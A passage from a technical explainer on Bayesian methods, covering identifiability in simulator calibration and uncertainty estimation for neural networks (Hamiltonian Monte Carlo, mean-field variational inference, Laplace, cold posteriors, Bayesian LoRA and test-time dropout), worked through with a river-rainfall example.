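where h(x) = ∫ (∂f/∂θ)(ξ) c(x, ξ) dξ, and H is the double integral of c(ξ, ξ′) multiplied by the gradients at ξ and ξ′. Every function drawn from the new process satisfies the condition. In practice, an average over many input points can replace the integrals, and for a slow simulator the emulator supplies the gradient.

For the river the gradient is x, so the condition is ∫ xδ(x) dx = 0. The discrepancy bx meets this condition only if b = 0, so the standard deviation of θ falls back from 0.106 to 0.037. With the Gaussian process discrepancy from the previous section, the standard deviation falls back from 0.067 to 0.037 if the modeller imposes the condition at the four observed rainfalls. The discrepancy can still bend the predicted curve, but it can no longer have the same effect as a change in θ.

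As in L2 calibration, the posterior misses the true share of 0.4 with the faulty gauge. Plumlee accepts this and treats the parameter as dependent on reality, the simulator and the chosen measure of fit. For the simulator θx and a true curve of 4x + x sin(5x) between 0 and 1, the best value is about 3.6 if the measure compares only the heights of the curves, and about 3.2 if it also compares their slopes. Both are below 4, the slope of the true curve at the origin, which is how O'Hagan defines the machine's efficiency.

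The orthogonality condition has a technical weakness as well, since it also holds at a θ that is only a local minimum of the gap, or even a maximum. Gu and Wang's scaled Gaussian process avoids this by restricting the size of the discrepancy instead of its shape. It treats the total squared discrepancy

Z = ∫ δ(x)² dx

as a random quantity with its own distribution. To draw a discrepancy, one draws Z and then a function from the Gaussian process among those with that total. If the distribution of Z favours small values, the posterior favours values of θ at which the simulator fits well on its own. In the river example, a distribution that halved the standard deviation of b to 0.05 would give θ a standard deviation of 0.062, between the results of the ordinary and the orthogonal prior.

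Gu and Wang judge a calibration by how well the simulator predicts reality, both with the discrepancy added and on its own. Their method is a compromise between these two criteria. It leaves θ without a sharp definition, because the estimate depends on how strongly the distribution of Z penalises large discrepancies. The method would also fail with the faulty gauge, because the discrepancy is large at the true θ of 0.4, so a stronger penalty moves the posterior further from the truth.

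### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Overstall and McGree drop the probability model for the observations altogether. Their general Bayesian calibration puts a loss in place of the negative log-likelihood in Bayes' rule. With the sum of squared errors S(θ) as the loss, the result is

p(θ | D) ∝ exp(−w S(θ)) × p(θ)

The posterior concentrates on the L2 value as data accumulate, without a Gaussian process for the discrepancy. The posterior resembles a GLUE weight, since it comes from a score rather than an error model. Unlike weights based on the efficiency, it does not depend on how the modeller groups the data, because the losses of separate batches add up.

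The factor w sets the width of the posterior, but the loss does not determine w. In the river example with a flat prior, w = 1 gives θ a standard deviation of 0.129. If the modeller records the flows in units one tenth the size, S becomes a hundred times larger and the standard deviation drops to 0.013, although the river has not changed. Setting w = 1/(2 × 0.2²) = 12.5 restores the ordinary posterior, but choosing that value requires knowing the size of the noise.

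Overstall and McGree propose two automatic ways to set the scale from the data. Both match the large-sample behaviour of the loss to that of a proper likelihood, one by matching its average and the other its whole distribution. For a single parameter, this sets the posterior's width by the sandwich variance. The method is simple and does not rely on a correct error model, but it gives no distribution for the observations, so the posterior for θ cannot be used to estimate how far the next flow may lie from the simulator's output.

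### Aiming at the physical value

Some statisticians want the physical value itself. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, split the gap between reality and a simulator run at any θ into two parts:

δ(x, θ) = α(x) + β(x)(θ − θₚ)

Here θₚ is the true physical value, α(x) is the error that remains at θₚ, and the other term is the error from using a wrong θ. This model is identifiable if the modeller fixes the average of α(x) in advance at some constant c. Li and Xiong show that if c is left unknown, a change in c can cancel a change in θₚ. For a falling ball, for example, they set c to a positive number to allow for air resistance. Without such knowledge, they suggest setting c = 0, or setting the average to zero only over a part of the range where the simulator is known to be accurate.

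In the river example, the estimate of θ depends on the average error c that the modeller assumes. The average flow in the four storms is 1.275 and the average rain is 2.5, so θ = (1.275 − c)/2.5. This share is 0.51 if c = 0 and 0.41 if c = 0.25, the right value for the faulty gauge. In one of Li and Xiong's tests, reality is 3x + sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1, and the simulator is θx. Their average estimate of θ from 31 observations was 2.997, while the L2 value is 2.52. But the sine wave averages exactly zero over this range, so the default c = 0 happened to be correct.

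A Bayesian version, *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, November 2026), adds a term for errors that do not grow in proportion to θ − θₚ, and puts Gaussian process priors on all the unknown functions. This gives θₚ a posterior distribution, which the 2022 method did not provide directly. Li and Xiong applied the method to the heat resistance of the multilayer mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making computer chips. The model predicted the mirrors' behaviour at temperatures far above those in the training data much more accurately than existing calibration methods did. The gain depends on the constants being roughly right, and on the remaining error staying small or regular at the new temperatures. The simple machine, with its growing friction, would fail the second condition unless the prior described the friction.

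*Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (August 2026) studies simulators with several outputs that depend on the same parameters, with a lithium-ion battery as the test case. Each value of θ has to be consistent with every output at once, so the discrepancies have less room to compensate for a wrong value. If the river simulator had a second output that also depended on θ, with equally good data and an independent discrepancy of the same size, the standard deviation of θ would fall from 0.106 to 0.075. But if one faulty gauge supplied the rain for both outputs, they would share the same b, and even unlimited data on both would leave the standard deviation at 0.1.

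## Giving a neural network a probability distribution over its weights

In calibration, the modeller often wants to know θ itself because it represents something physical, whereas a neural network's parameters have no meaning outside the network and only its predictions matter. A network can have millions of parameters, and a great many settings of them fit the same data.

A neural network builds a complicated function out of many simple ones. With inputs x₁ to x_p and one layer of m hidden units, it computes

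f(x) = v₀ + v₁h₁(x) + … + v_m h_m(x)

h_j(x) = φ(a_j + w_j1 x₁ + … + w_jp x_p)

Each hidden unit h_j takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed curve φ, which is often S-shaped. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. The adjustable numbers v, a and w are all called weights. The river model θx is the smallest case, with one input, one weight and no hidden units, while deep networks stack many layers of hidden units. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of data.

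A Bayesian neural network treats all its weights as the first section treated θ, and averages the predictions over their posterior. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, derived error bars for the weights and the output this way, and used the evidence p(D) to compare network designs. Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, a thesis that became a book in 1996, computed the average by Markov chain Monte Carlo. He got good results with large networks on small data sets, and concluded that a Bayesian need not limit a network's size to suit the amount of data.

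The posterior over the weights has no closed-form formula, and it has many peaks. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A network with one layer of ten hidden units therefore has about 3.6 million arrangements of the same weights that make identical predictions, and the posterior has a copy of every peak for each arrangement. Modellers either draw samples from the posterior or replace it with a simpler distribution.

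### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A Markov chain needs only the product of likelihood and prior, because the unknown p(D) cancels when the algorithm compares two points. But the chains from earlier sections would hardly move here, because with millions of weights almost every jump of useful length lands somewhere much worse. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient, the slope of the posterior in every direction, to make long moves that stay in good regions:

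1. Treat the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is −log(likelihood × prior), so that good fits lie in valleys.
2. Give the particle a random push, with a separate momentum for each weight.
3. Simulate its motion in many small steps. Each step needs the gradient over the whole data set.
4. Accept the end point with a probability that depends on how well the simulation conserved energy. An exact simulation would always pass, so this test corrects the error of the finite steps.
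5. Record the weights and start again with a new push.

In the long run the recorded weights are a sample from the exact posterior. The method is slow because of step 3, where a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, while ordinary training may need a few hundred in total. Faster versions, called stochastic gradient Monte Carlo, estimate the gradient from a small batch, add random noise to each update and skip the test in step 4, so their samples only approximate the posterior.

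### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into ordinary training. The modeller chooses a simple family of distributions q and looks for the member closest to the posterior p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p), measures how far q is from p. It is the average of log q(w) − log p(w) over weights w drawn from q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

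Nobody can compute the divergence from the posterior directly, since it contains p(D). But it is linked to a quantity that is computable:

log p(D) = bound + KL(q ‖ posterior)

bound = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The left side does not depend on q, so raising the bound lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The bound is higher when weights drawn from q fit the data better, and lower when q is further from the prior.

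For the river with a standard normal prior on θ, and q normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the bound is, apart from a constant,

−(S(m) + 30s²)/0.08 − (m² + s²)/2 + ln s

The 30s² is the extra squared error from scattering θ around m, and the ln s term raises the objective as the distribution widens. The maximum lies at s² = 1/751, or s = 0.0365, with m = 0.499. This is the exact posterior because the chosen family contains it.

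For a large network, nearly everyone uses the mean-field family, in which every weight has its own independent normal distribution. The best-known algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, draws random weights from q, computes the bound and adjusts every mean and standard deviation by gradient descent. The introduction *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the change to normal training as adding one term, the divergence from the prior, to the loss. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the method doubles the number of values to learn. Predictions also take more computation because the user has to average over many draws; the benchmark software *probly* (2026) uses 100. Test-time dropout can also be interpreted as variational inference, with a different family.

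### The price of independent weights

Suppose the river has a second rain gauge, and in all four storms it showed the same reading as the first. The model is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise

with x₁ = x₂ = x in the data and a standard normal prior on each weight. The data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂, which has posterior mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.037. About the difference they give no information, so it keeps its prior. Each weight alone is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the two have a correlation of −0.999.

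The mean-field family cannot represent this correlation. The extra squared error in the bound is 30 times the variance of w₁ + w₂, which for correlated weights is

30s₁² + 30s₂² + 60 × covariance

In the exact posterior the negative covariance cancels almost all of the other two terms, so both weights can vary widely. If the weights are independent, the covariance is zero and each weight has to stay close to its mean. The best value is again s = 0.0365 for each. The table gives the resulting standard deviation of the average flow w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, without the noise:

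| Input (x₁, x₂) | Exact posterior | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| (5, 0) | 3.54 | 0.18 |
| (5, −5) | 7.07 | 0.26 |

The input (5, 0) is a storm that reached only the first gauge. The data contain no similar storm, so the exact posterior gives a very uncertain prediction, while the approximation gives a more certain prediction than it does for the familiar case. The input (5, −5) could not occur, because rain cannot be negative, but it isolates the difference between the weights. For this input the approximation understates the standard deviation by a factor of 27.

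At (5, 5) the mean-field approximation instead overestimates the variance. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove that, for linear models with a prior of equal width in all directions, the mean-field variance of the prediction is at least as large as the exact one when averaged over the training inputs. They also show that the ratio of the approximate to the exact variance, averaged over the principal directions of the exact posterior, equals one. In the example the ratios are 1.9987 along the data and 0.0013 across them.

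With two weights, the ratio along the data cannot exceed 2, but with more weights it can be larger. If a hundred gauges all gave the same reading, the exact standard deviation for a rain of 5 at every gauge would still be 0.18, and the mean-field value would be 1.82. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a wavy curve with two small networks. In the region of the data, the network with layers 512 units wide had much wider intervals than the one with 16-unit layers. A mean-field network can therefore give intervals that are too wide on familiar inputs and too narrow on unfamiliar ones. The narrow intervals are more dangerous, because users want a warning when an input is unfamiliar.

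### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation begins with a network that someone has already trained:

1. Find the weights with the highest posterior density. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights does this, at least approximately.
2. Measure how sharply the log posterior curves at that point, in every direction and for every pair of weights. The result is a matrix H.
3. Use a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with covariance matrix H⁻¹. Where the posterior is sharply curved the distribution is narrow, and where it is flat the distribution is wide.

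Most users also approximate the network as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. If J is the row vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, the variance of the prediction is then JH⁻¹Jᵀ, which can be computed without sampling.

For the two gauges the posterior is exactly normal, so the Laplace approximation returns the exact 7.07 at (5, −5). But with ten million weights, H has 100 trillion entries, so modellers simplify it. If they keep only the diagonal, they lose the covariance between weights, and the example again gives 0.26. The approximation also describes only one peak of the posterior.

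### Cold posteriors

By 2020 researchers had several ways to sample from the posterior of a deep network. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested how well such samples predict. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and a smaller network on film reviews from IMDB. For the photographs they ran stochastic gradient Monte Carlo for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. These averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way.

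They then sampled from a sharpened posterior,

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T)

where T is called the temperature and T = 1 is Bayes' rule. A "cold" posterior has T below 1. With a flat prior, T = 0.1 is the same as counting every observation ten times, so the four storms would count as forty and the standard deviation of θ would fall from 0.037 to 0.012. On the photographs, accuracy improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and the average beat the single network even at T = 0.0001. On the reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors without making much of it, one of them because of a programming mistake.

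This result was awkward for Bayesian deep learning because no other temperature should do better on average than T = 1 if the model and prior are right and the computation is exact. Wenzel and colleagues tested the sampler first. On artificial data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 is best by construction, the sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and showed no cold posterior effect. On real data, changing the batch size did not remove the effect. They therefore suspected the prior, a standard normal distribution for each weight. A typical network drawn from it assigned nearly all images to the same few classes, but using normal priors with other variances did not remove the effect either.

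### The reference runs of 2021

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, removed most doubts about the sampler by running full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on similar networks, with the data spread over 512 specialised processors. For the photographs they ran three chains. Each sample took 70,248 small steps, and each step required a pass through all 40,960 training images. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the other 240, so the whole run took more than 60 million passes.

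The table compares the result with those of methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of test images to which a method assigns the same class as the reference run. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, agreement compares one chain with the other two. The last column gives accuracy on images that the researchers corrupted, for instance with noise.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy, corrupted images |
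|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| One network, ordinary training | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Stochastic gradient Monte Carlo | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |

At temperature T = 1, the Bayesian average was the most accurate method on the ordinary test images. Some researchers regard the 50 separately trained networks as an approximate posterior sample, and these networks were closer to the reference than mean-field inference was. On the reviews, T = 1 gave the highest accuracy of the temperatures Izmailov and colleagues tried.

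Izmailov and colleagues used no data augmentation (adding flipped and shifted copies of the images) when they measured the gain over ordinary training, because augmentation has no clean Bayesian interpretation. A similar network trained in the ordinary way with augmentation reached 92.2% in experiments by Wenzel and colleagues.

The failure on corrupted images is a more serious problem for the Bayesian case, because people often recommend Bayesian networks for exactly such changes in the data. The two-gauge example suggests one reason. For a storm at the first gauge only, the best-fitting weights predict a flow of 1.25, while samples from the exact posterior scatter around this value with a standard deviation of 3.54. A sampled network also keeps random weights in every direction that the training data do not constrain, and corrupted images can make those weights affect the predictions. Izmailov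 and colleagues found that a colder posterior made the predictions much more robust to noise, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Explanations for the cold posterior effect

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect to data augmentation, because it disappeared when they switched augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code. Flipped and shifted copies give the network more information than the original images alone, but each image still counts only once in the likelihood. A lower temperature roughly corrects for this. Augmentation cannot explain the result on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues used none there. The two experiments on reviews used different samplers and different prior variances (1 in 2020 and 1/40 in 2021), so either may have caused the difference in results.

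Aitchison argued in 2021 that people who build image datasets keep only pictures whose class is clear, for example because several people agreed on it. Each label then carries as much evidence as several ordinary labels, and a likelihood that treats it as one uncertain label understates that evidence.

Odgers and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require a fault in the model. Cooling a mean-field posterior multiplies its variances by T. In the two-gauge example, T = 0.5 lowers the standard deviation at (5, 5) from 0.26 to the exact 0.18. At (5, −5) the approximation would need T = 751 to reach the exact value, so one temperature cannot correct both errors. In regression tests on real data, they found that temperatures below 1 brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones for inputs like the training data, while unfamiliar inputs often required temperatures above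 1.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) is the most direct comparison so far. It combined seven approximate methods with up to four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on three image collections, without data augmentation. The family of priors made hardly any difference. The cold posterior effect was strong for mean-field methods, varied for the Laplace approximation, and was weak for methods that train a group of networks and push them apart. Mean-field methods predicted worst even at their best temperature. Because the effect appeared without augmentation and changed with the method, the approximation must account for a good part of it, at least with these methods that need little compute. The comparison is a weaker test of priors because it fixed the width of each prior in advance.

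They advise users to choose the method first, then tune the temperature on held-out data, and consider the family of priors last. This is sensible for prediction, but the tuned distribution no longer represents what the data and the prior imply about the weights. The temperature has become a setting like the exponent in GLUE, though it is chosen by testing on held-out data rather than by habit.

The effect also occurs outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that Bayesian agents learning simplified Atari games by trial and error scored higher at lower temperatures, even though such agents start with little data and rely on good uncertainty estimates to explore.

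### Sampling at larger scale, and sampling only a part

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling is now fast enough for practical use. They say it takes about as long as ordinary training if each chain starts from a network that such training has already found. Their evidence is a set of results from other papers, chosen to support their argument. For a network of 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, sampling reached 91% accuracy, against 90% for an ensemble of separately trained networks, and gave slightly better probabilities. For one of 73 million weights, the average negative log probability of the right class was 0.31, against 0.56 for a baseline that averages the weights from one training run. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee that a chain has converged for such a network.

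They regard the computation needed for prediction as the main obstacle, because every sample is a complete copy of the network that has to process each new input. By their estimate, predictions from recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as predictions from one network. They propose compressing many samples into a few good ones, but methods for this are at an early stage.

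For large language models, researchers usually treat only a small part of the model as uncertain. Many users adapt such a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, LoRA learns 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Bayesian low-rank adaptation, as *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) defines it, gives the thin matrices a prior and a posterior and treats the frozen weights as known.

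Researchers have adapted all the approximations described above to this setting. Yang and colleagues used a Laplace approximation. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) uses variational inference in a space with as few dimensions as the rank, which adds only about 1,000 parameters. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the calibration error, the gap between the stated confidence and the share of right answers, by up to 84% in models of 7 to 30 billion weights. Its accuracy remains competitive, and training takes about 1.2 times the resources of ordinary adaptation.

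These gains are real, but the posterior covers only the adapter. If w₂ is frozen at 0.25 in the two-gauge example, the uncertainty about w₁ alone gives a standard deviation of 0.18 at (5, 5), which is correct, and also 0.18 at (5, −5), where the correct value is 7.07. A partial posterior can thus work well on the task at hand and still greatly understate the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which weights it covers. In an experiment that Sommer and Rügamer list, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights of the language model Llama 3. Its score for detecting unfamiliar text (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.80 to 0.95, while its predictions of English text became slightly worse.

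Sommer and Rügamer think such methods are most clearly useful when a language model chooses among fixed answers, as in sorting medical cases. In open-ended writing, many continuations are equally good, and it is still unclear how much it helps to know how uncertain the weights are.

### What a prior on weights means

Nobody can explain why the weight between two particular hidden units should be near zero in the way a hydrologist can explain why the share of rain that reaches a river should be near 0.4. Neal wrote in his thesis that a prior over the weights "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". The usual choice is an independent normal distribution with mean zero for each weight. It is convenient because its logarithm is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is the "weight decay" of ordinary training. MacKay used the evidence to set the strength of this penalty.

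The prior on the weights matters because it implies a prior over functions, which can be strange. With two gauges, standard normal priors give the share w₁ + w₂ a standard deviation of 1.41, and 74% of the prior probability falls on shares below zero or above one. With a hundred gauges, the standard deviation is 10 and 96% of the probability falls outside that range. A prior that looks harmless for one weight therefore implies more extreme functions as the network grows, unless the modeller narrows each weight's prior.

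*Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1994) shows that if the standard deviation of the weights from m hidden units to the output shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, the prior over functions converges to a sensible limit as m grows. For normal priors and one hidden layer, this limit is a Gaussian process, the same kind of prior that Kennedy and O'Hagan use for the discrepancy. Its smoothness depends on the activation function φ and on the priors for the input weights. The modeller can draw functions from the prior and check whether they look plausible, as Wenzel and colleagues did.

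Defenders of the simple prior cite Izmailov and colleagues, who got accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9% on film reviews with three different families of priors and found that a wide range of variances worked well. Izmailov's group concluded that the network's design affects the prior over functions more than the distribution of its weights does. However, Fortuin and colleagues reported in 2022 that heavier-tailed priors improved predictions and weakened the cold posterior effect when they used stochastic gradient Monte Carlo.

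Accuracy on familiar inputs is a poor test of a prior, because the data dominate there. If the modeller narrows both priors in the two-gauge example from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.1, the prediction at (5, 5) moves from 2.50 to 2.34, and its standard deviation only from 0.183 to 0.177. At (5, −5), the standard deviation drops from 7.07 to 0.71. Although 7.07 was the exact result, it is just the prior standard deviation multiplied by the length of the input vector, and reflects nothing learned about the river. A normal prior on weights is therefore easy to defend for predictions near the data, but the uncertainty it produces far from the data deserves trust only if someone has checked the functions it implies there.

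Some modellers now take the prior from earlier training. In its test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *probly* centres the prior for each weight on the value in an already trained network, with a standard deviation of 0.05. This prior represents a meaningful assumption, that the right weights are close to ones that already work. But if the earlier training used the same photographs, the posterior counts the data twice and is too narrow, for the same reason as a cold posterior.

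## Using dropout at prediction time

The approximations described so far all add work to ordinary training, but test-time dropout adds none if the network already uses dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting.

During training, dropout keeps each unit of a layer with probability p and sets the outputs of the rest to zero. The dropout rate, 1 − p, is the average share of units dropped. Each training example gets a new random mask of kept and dropped units, and the outputs of the kept units are usually multiplied by 1/p to make up for the missing ones. A unit therefore cannot rely on any other particular unit being present, which makes it harder for the network to memorise chance patterns in the training data. To make predictions, the user normally switches dropout off and runs the complete network once.

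Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. For a new input, run the network T times, each time with a new random mask.
3. Take the mean of the T outputs as the prediction.
4. Take the variance of the T outputs as the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and add the variance of the noise.

With ŷ₁ to ŷ_T for the outputs and τ for the precision of the noise (one divided by its variance), the predictive variance is

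Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σ ŷₜ)²

Gal and Ghahramani tested dropout at prediction time on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They rotated an image of a 1 in steps to get 12 images and ran 100 passes on each. The network classified the sixth and seventh images as a 5. A single pass could give the 5 a high probability for these images, but over the 100 passes the scores of several digits overlapped widely. A post office could use this overlap to pick out images for a person to read.

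### From dropout to a variational bound

Gal and Ghahramani argue that training a network with dropout is already an approximate form of variational inference. The random masking defines the approximating distribution q over the weights. Each layer has a matrix M of trainable parameters, and a draw from q sets random columns of M to zero. Training adjusts M to maximise the variational lower bound.

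The bound's first term, the fit to the data, is an average over all masks. Dropout gives an unbiased estimate of that average by running each training example with one random mask. The second term, the distance from the prior, can be approximated by an expression with the same form as weight decay. Maximising the bound therefore amounts to minimising the usual training loss, the average error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The result is for a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each layer's output is the next layer's input.

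The two losses agree only if the constants match, which requires

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

Here N is the number of observations, and 1/l is the standard deviation of the prior on each weight. For the river, with a standard normal prior (l = 1), p = 0.9, four storms and the known noise precision of 1/0.04 = 25, the weight decay is 0.0045. For eight storms it is half that.

The formula makes τ consistent with the weight decay, but it does not measure the noise. A user who keeps the weight decay at 0.0045 and trains on eight storms gets τ = 12.5, a noise standard deviation of 0.28 instead of 0.2, although the river has not changed. In their own tests, Gal and Ghahramani instead searched for the τ that gave held-out data the highest probability, and set the weight decay to match.

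They compared the result with two earlier approximations on ten standard regression data sets. Dropout gave the held-out data the highest probability on all ten. On Boston house prices, its typical error was 2.97, against 3.01 and 4.32 for the other methods and 3.07 for the same network without dropout. These results show that the predictions improved, but not that the spread of the passes is close to that of the exact posterior.

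### Layers, rate and number of passes

The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but many users apply it only near the output, as Gal and Ghahramani did in the digit network. The method then assigns no uncertainty to the earlier layers, as with the frozen weights in low-rank adaptation.

Dropping the inputs themselves is usually a bad idea. If a network has only three inputs, losing one changes the prediction problem. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) also show in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, with dropped inputs, a network of any depth can be unable to have a small spread at both of two points where its predictions differ greatly.

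Published dropout rates vary a hundredfold. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.5 before the last layer of the digit network, 0.1 or 0.2 in networks with 1,024 units per layer, and 0.05 or 0.005 in networks with 50 units. Many users choose the rate that gives the best accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a grid search over the rate and the weight decay. Accuracy peaked at rates between 0.08 and 0.18, and the final network used 0.125. Accuracy depends mainly on the mean of the passes, so such a search does little to test whether their spread is right.

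Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their graphs and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. If the outputs are roughly normal, the standard deviation estimated from ten passes is typically off by about a quarter, and from 100 passes by about 7%. The passes can run in parallel, so together they need not take longer than a single pass. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that small devices may lack the capacity for this, and then prediction time grows with the number of passes.

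### The river with one weight

Suppose the modeller applies dropout to the river model's only input, the rain, with a keep probability of 0.9 and outputs rescaled by 1/0.9. With w for the weight, a pass gives a flow of wx/0.9 nine times out of ten and zero otherwise. Averaged over the masks, the squared error on the four storms is

S(w) + 30w² × (1 − p)/p = S(w) + 30w²/9

The second term is the variance that the masks add. The minimum is at w = 0.5/(1 + 1/9) = 0.45.

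At x = 5, each pass therefore gives either 2.5 or 0. The mean is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, while the exact posterior gives 2.5 and 0.183. With the noise added, the predictive standard deviation is 0.78 instead of 0.27. With ten passes, there is a 35% chance that none of them drops the rain input, and the estimated spread is then zero.

If four more storms repeat the first four, both terms of the loss double and the minimum stays where it was. The standard deviation from dropout is still 0.75, while the exact standard deviation falls to 0.129. Reducing the weight decay as the data grow, as the formula for τ requires, does not shrink the dropout spread. With a standard normal prior, it is 0.749 after four storms and approaches 0.75 as more are added. Any four storms with the same rain and the same best fit of 0.5 also give 0.75, however scattered the data are.

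Ian Osband argued in a 2016 note on the "dangers of dropout" that the variation caused by a fixed dropout rate does not measure epistemic uncertainty, because it does not shrink as a model learns. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrected a derivation in the note and proved the main point for any network. The training loss is an average over the data, so duplicating every observation leaves the trained weights and the distribution of predictions across dropout passes unchanged. Osband and colleagues concede that exact duplicates are a contrived case, but the spread from dropout also failed to narrow when they trained a network with two layers of 20 units on growing amounts of data.

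A constant spread leads to bad decisions when a program uses it to decide what to try next. Osband and colleagues consider a choice between two slot machines, one of which pays slightly more often. Before each play, the program runs its network once with a random mask and picks the machine with the higher predicted payout. The mask always has some chance of removing every unit that raises the better machine's predicted payout, so the program keeps choosing the worse machine at a constant rate, however long it has played.

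Gal and Ghahramani had seen a mild form of this themselves. Their simulated agent collected rewards in a small two-dimensional world and chose its moves with dropout in the same way. It reached a given level of reward after 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by making occasional random moves needed 175. But the dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attributed to its continued random choices.

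### Learning the rate

One remedy is to lower the dropout rate as data accumulate. In the river example, a rate of 0.54% would give the exact 0.183 after four storms, and half that rate would give 0.129 after eight. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed rate is a "degeneracy" and that the right rate falls to zero as the data grow without limit. A user can search for the rate that gives held-out data the highest probability, but each candidate rate requires a new training run, and if each layer has its own rate, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers.

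Gal and colleagues instead learn the rate by gradient descent, together with the weights. This needs two changes. A mask of zeros and ones jumps abruptly and has no usable gradient, so they replace it with random numbers that lie mostly close to 0 or 1 and vary smoothly with the rate. They also restore a part of the bound that ordinary training can ignore because it is constant when the rate is fixed. For a layer with K units and rate r, this part is K times the entropy

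H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

The entropy is largest at r = 0.5, so it pulls the dropout rate towards that value, more strongly in wide layers, while the fit to the data pulls the rate towards zero.

They tested this on points scattered around a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1, using a network with three layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 points, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. With more data, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value. On a set of standard regression problems, the learned rate for the input layer always fell to almost zero, which agrees with the advice not to drop inputs.

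The river example shows how close this comes to the exact answer. Suppose several units each receive the rain, with their own weights and masks, and the network adds up their outputs. The table gives the standard deviation of the passes at x = 5, first for a fixed dropout rate of 10% and then for the rate that optimises the bound, with a standard normal prior on each weight and the noise held at 0.2. The exact figures are 0.183 and 0.129 for any number of units.

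| Units | Fixed rate, four or eight storms | Learned rate, four storms | Learned rate, eight storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

At the fixed rate, the spread depends on the width of the network, and the near-perfect 0.19 for 20 units after four storms is a coincidence. With a single unit, dropping it means predicting no flow. That contradicts the data, so the learned rate is practically zero and the prediction appears certain. With 20 units, the learned rate correctly falls when the data double, but too slowly, from 37% to 29%. With 100 units, the entropy outweighs the data and the rate stays near 50%. Learning the rate thus answers Osband's objection in principle, but the resulting spread can still be too small or too large. Osband and colleagues similarly note that the method has no guarantee on its error relative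 to exact inference.

*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) changes the training objective by replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with an alpha-divergence, a different measure of distance from the posterior. It reports better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than standard dropout inference.

### Whether the method is Bayesian

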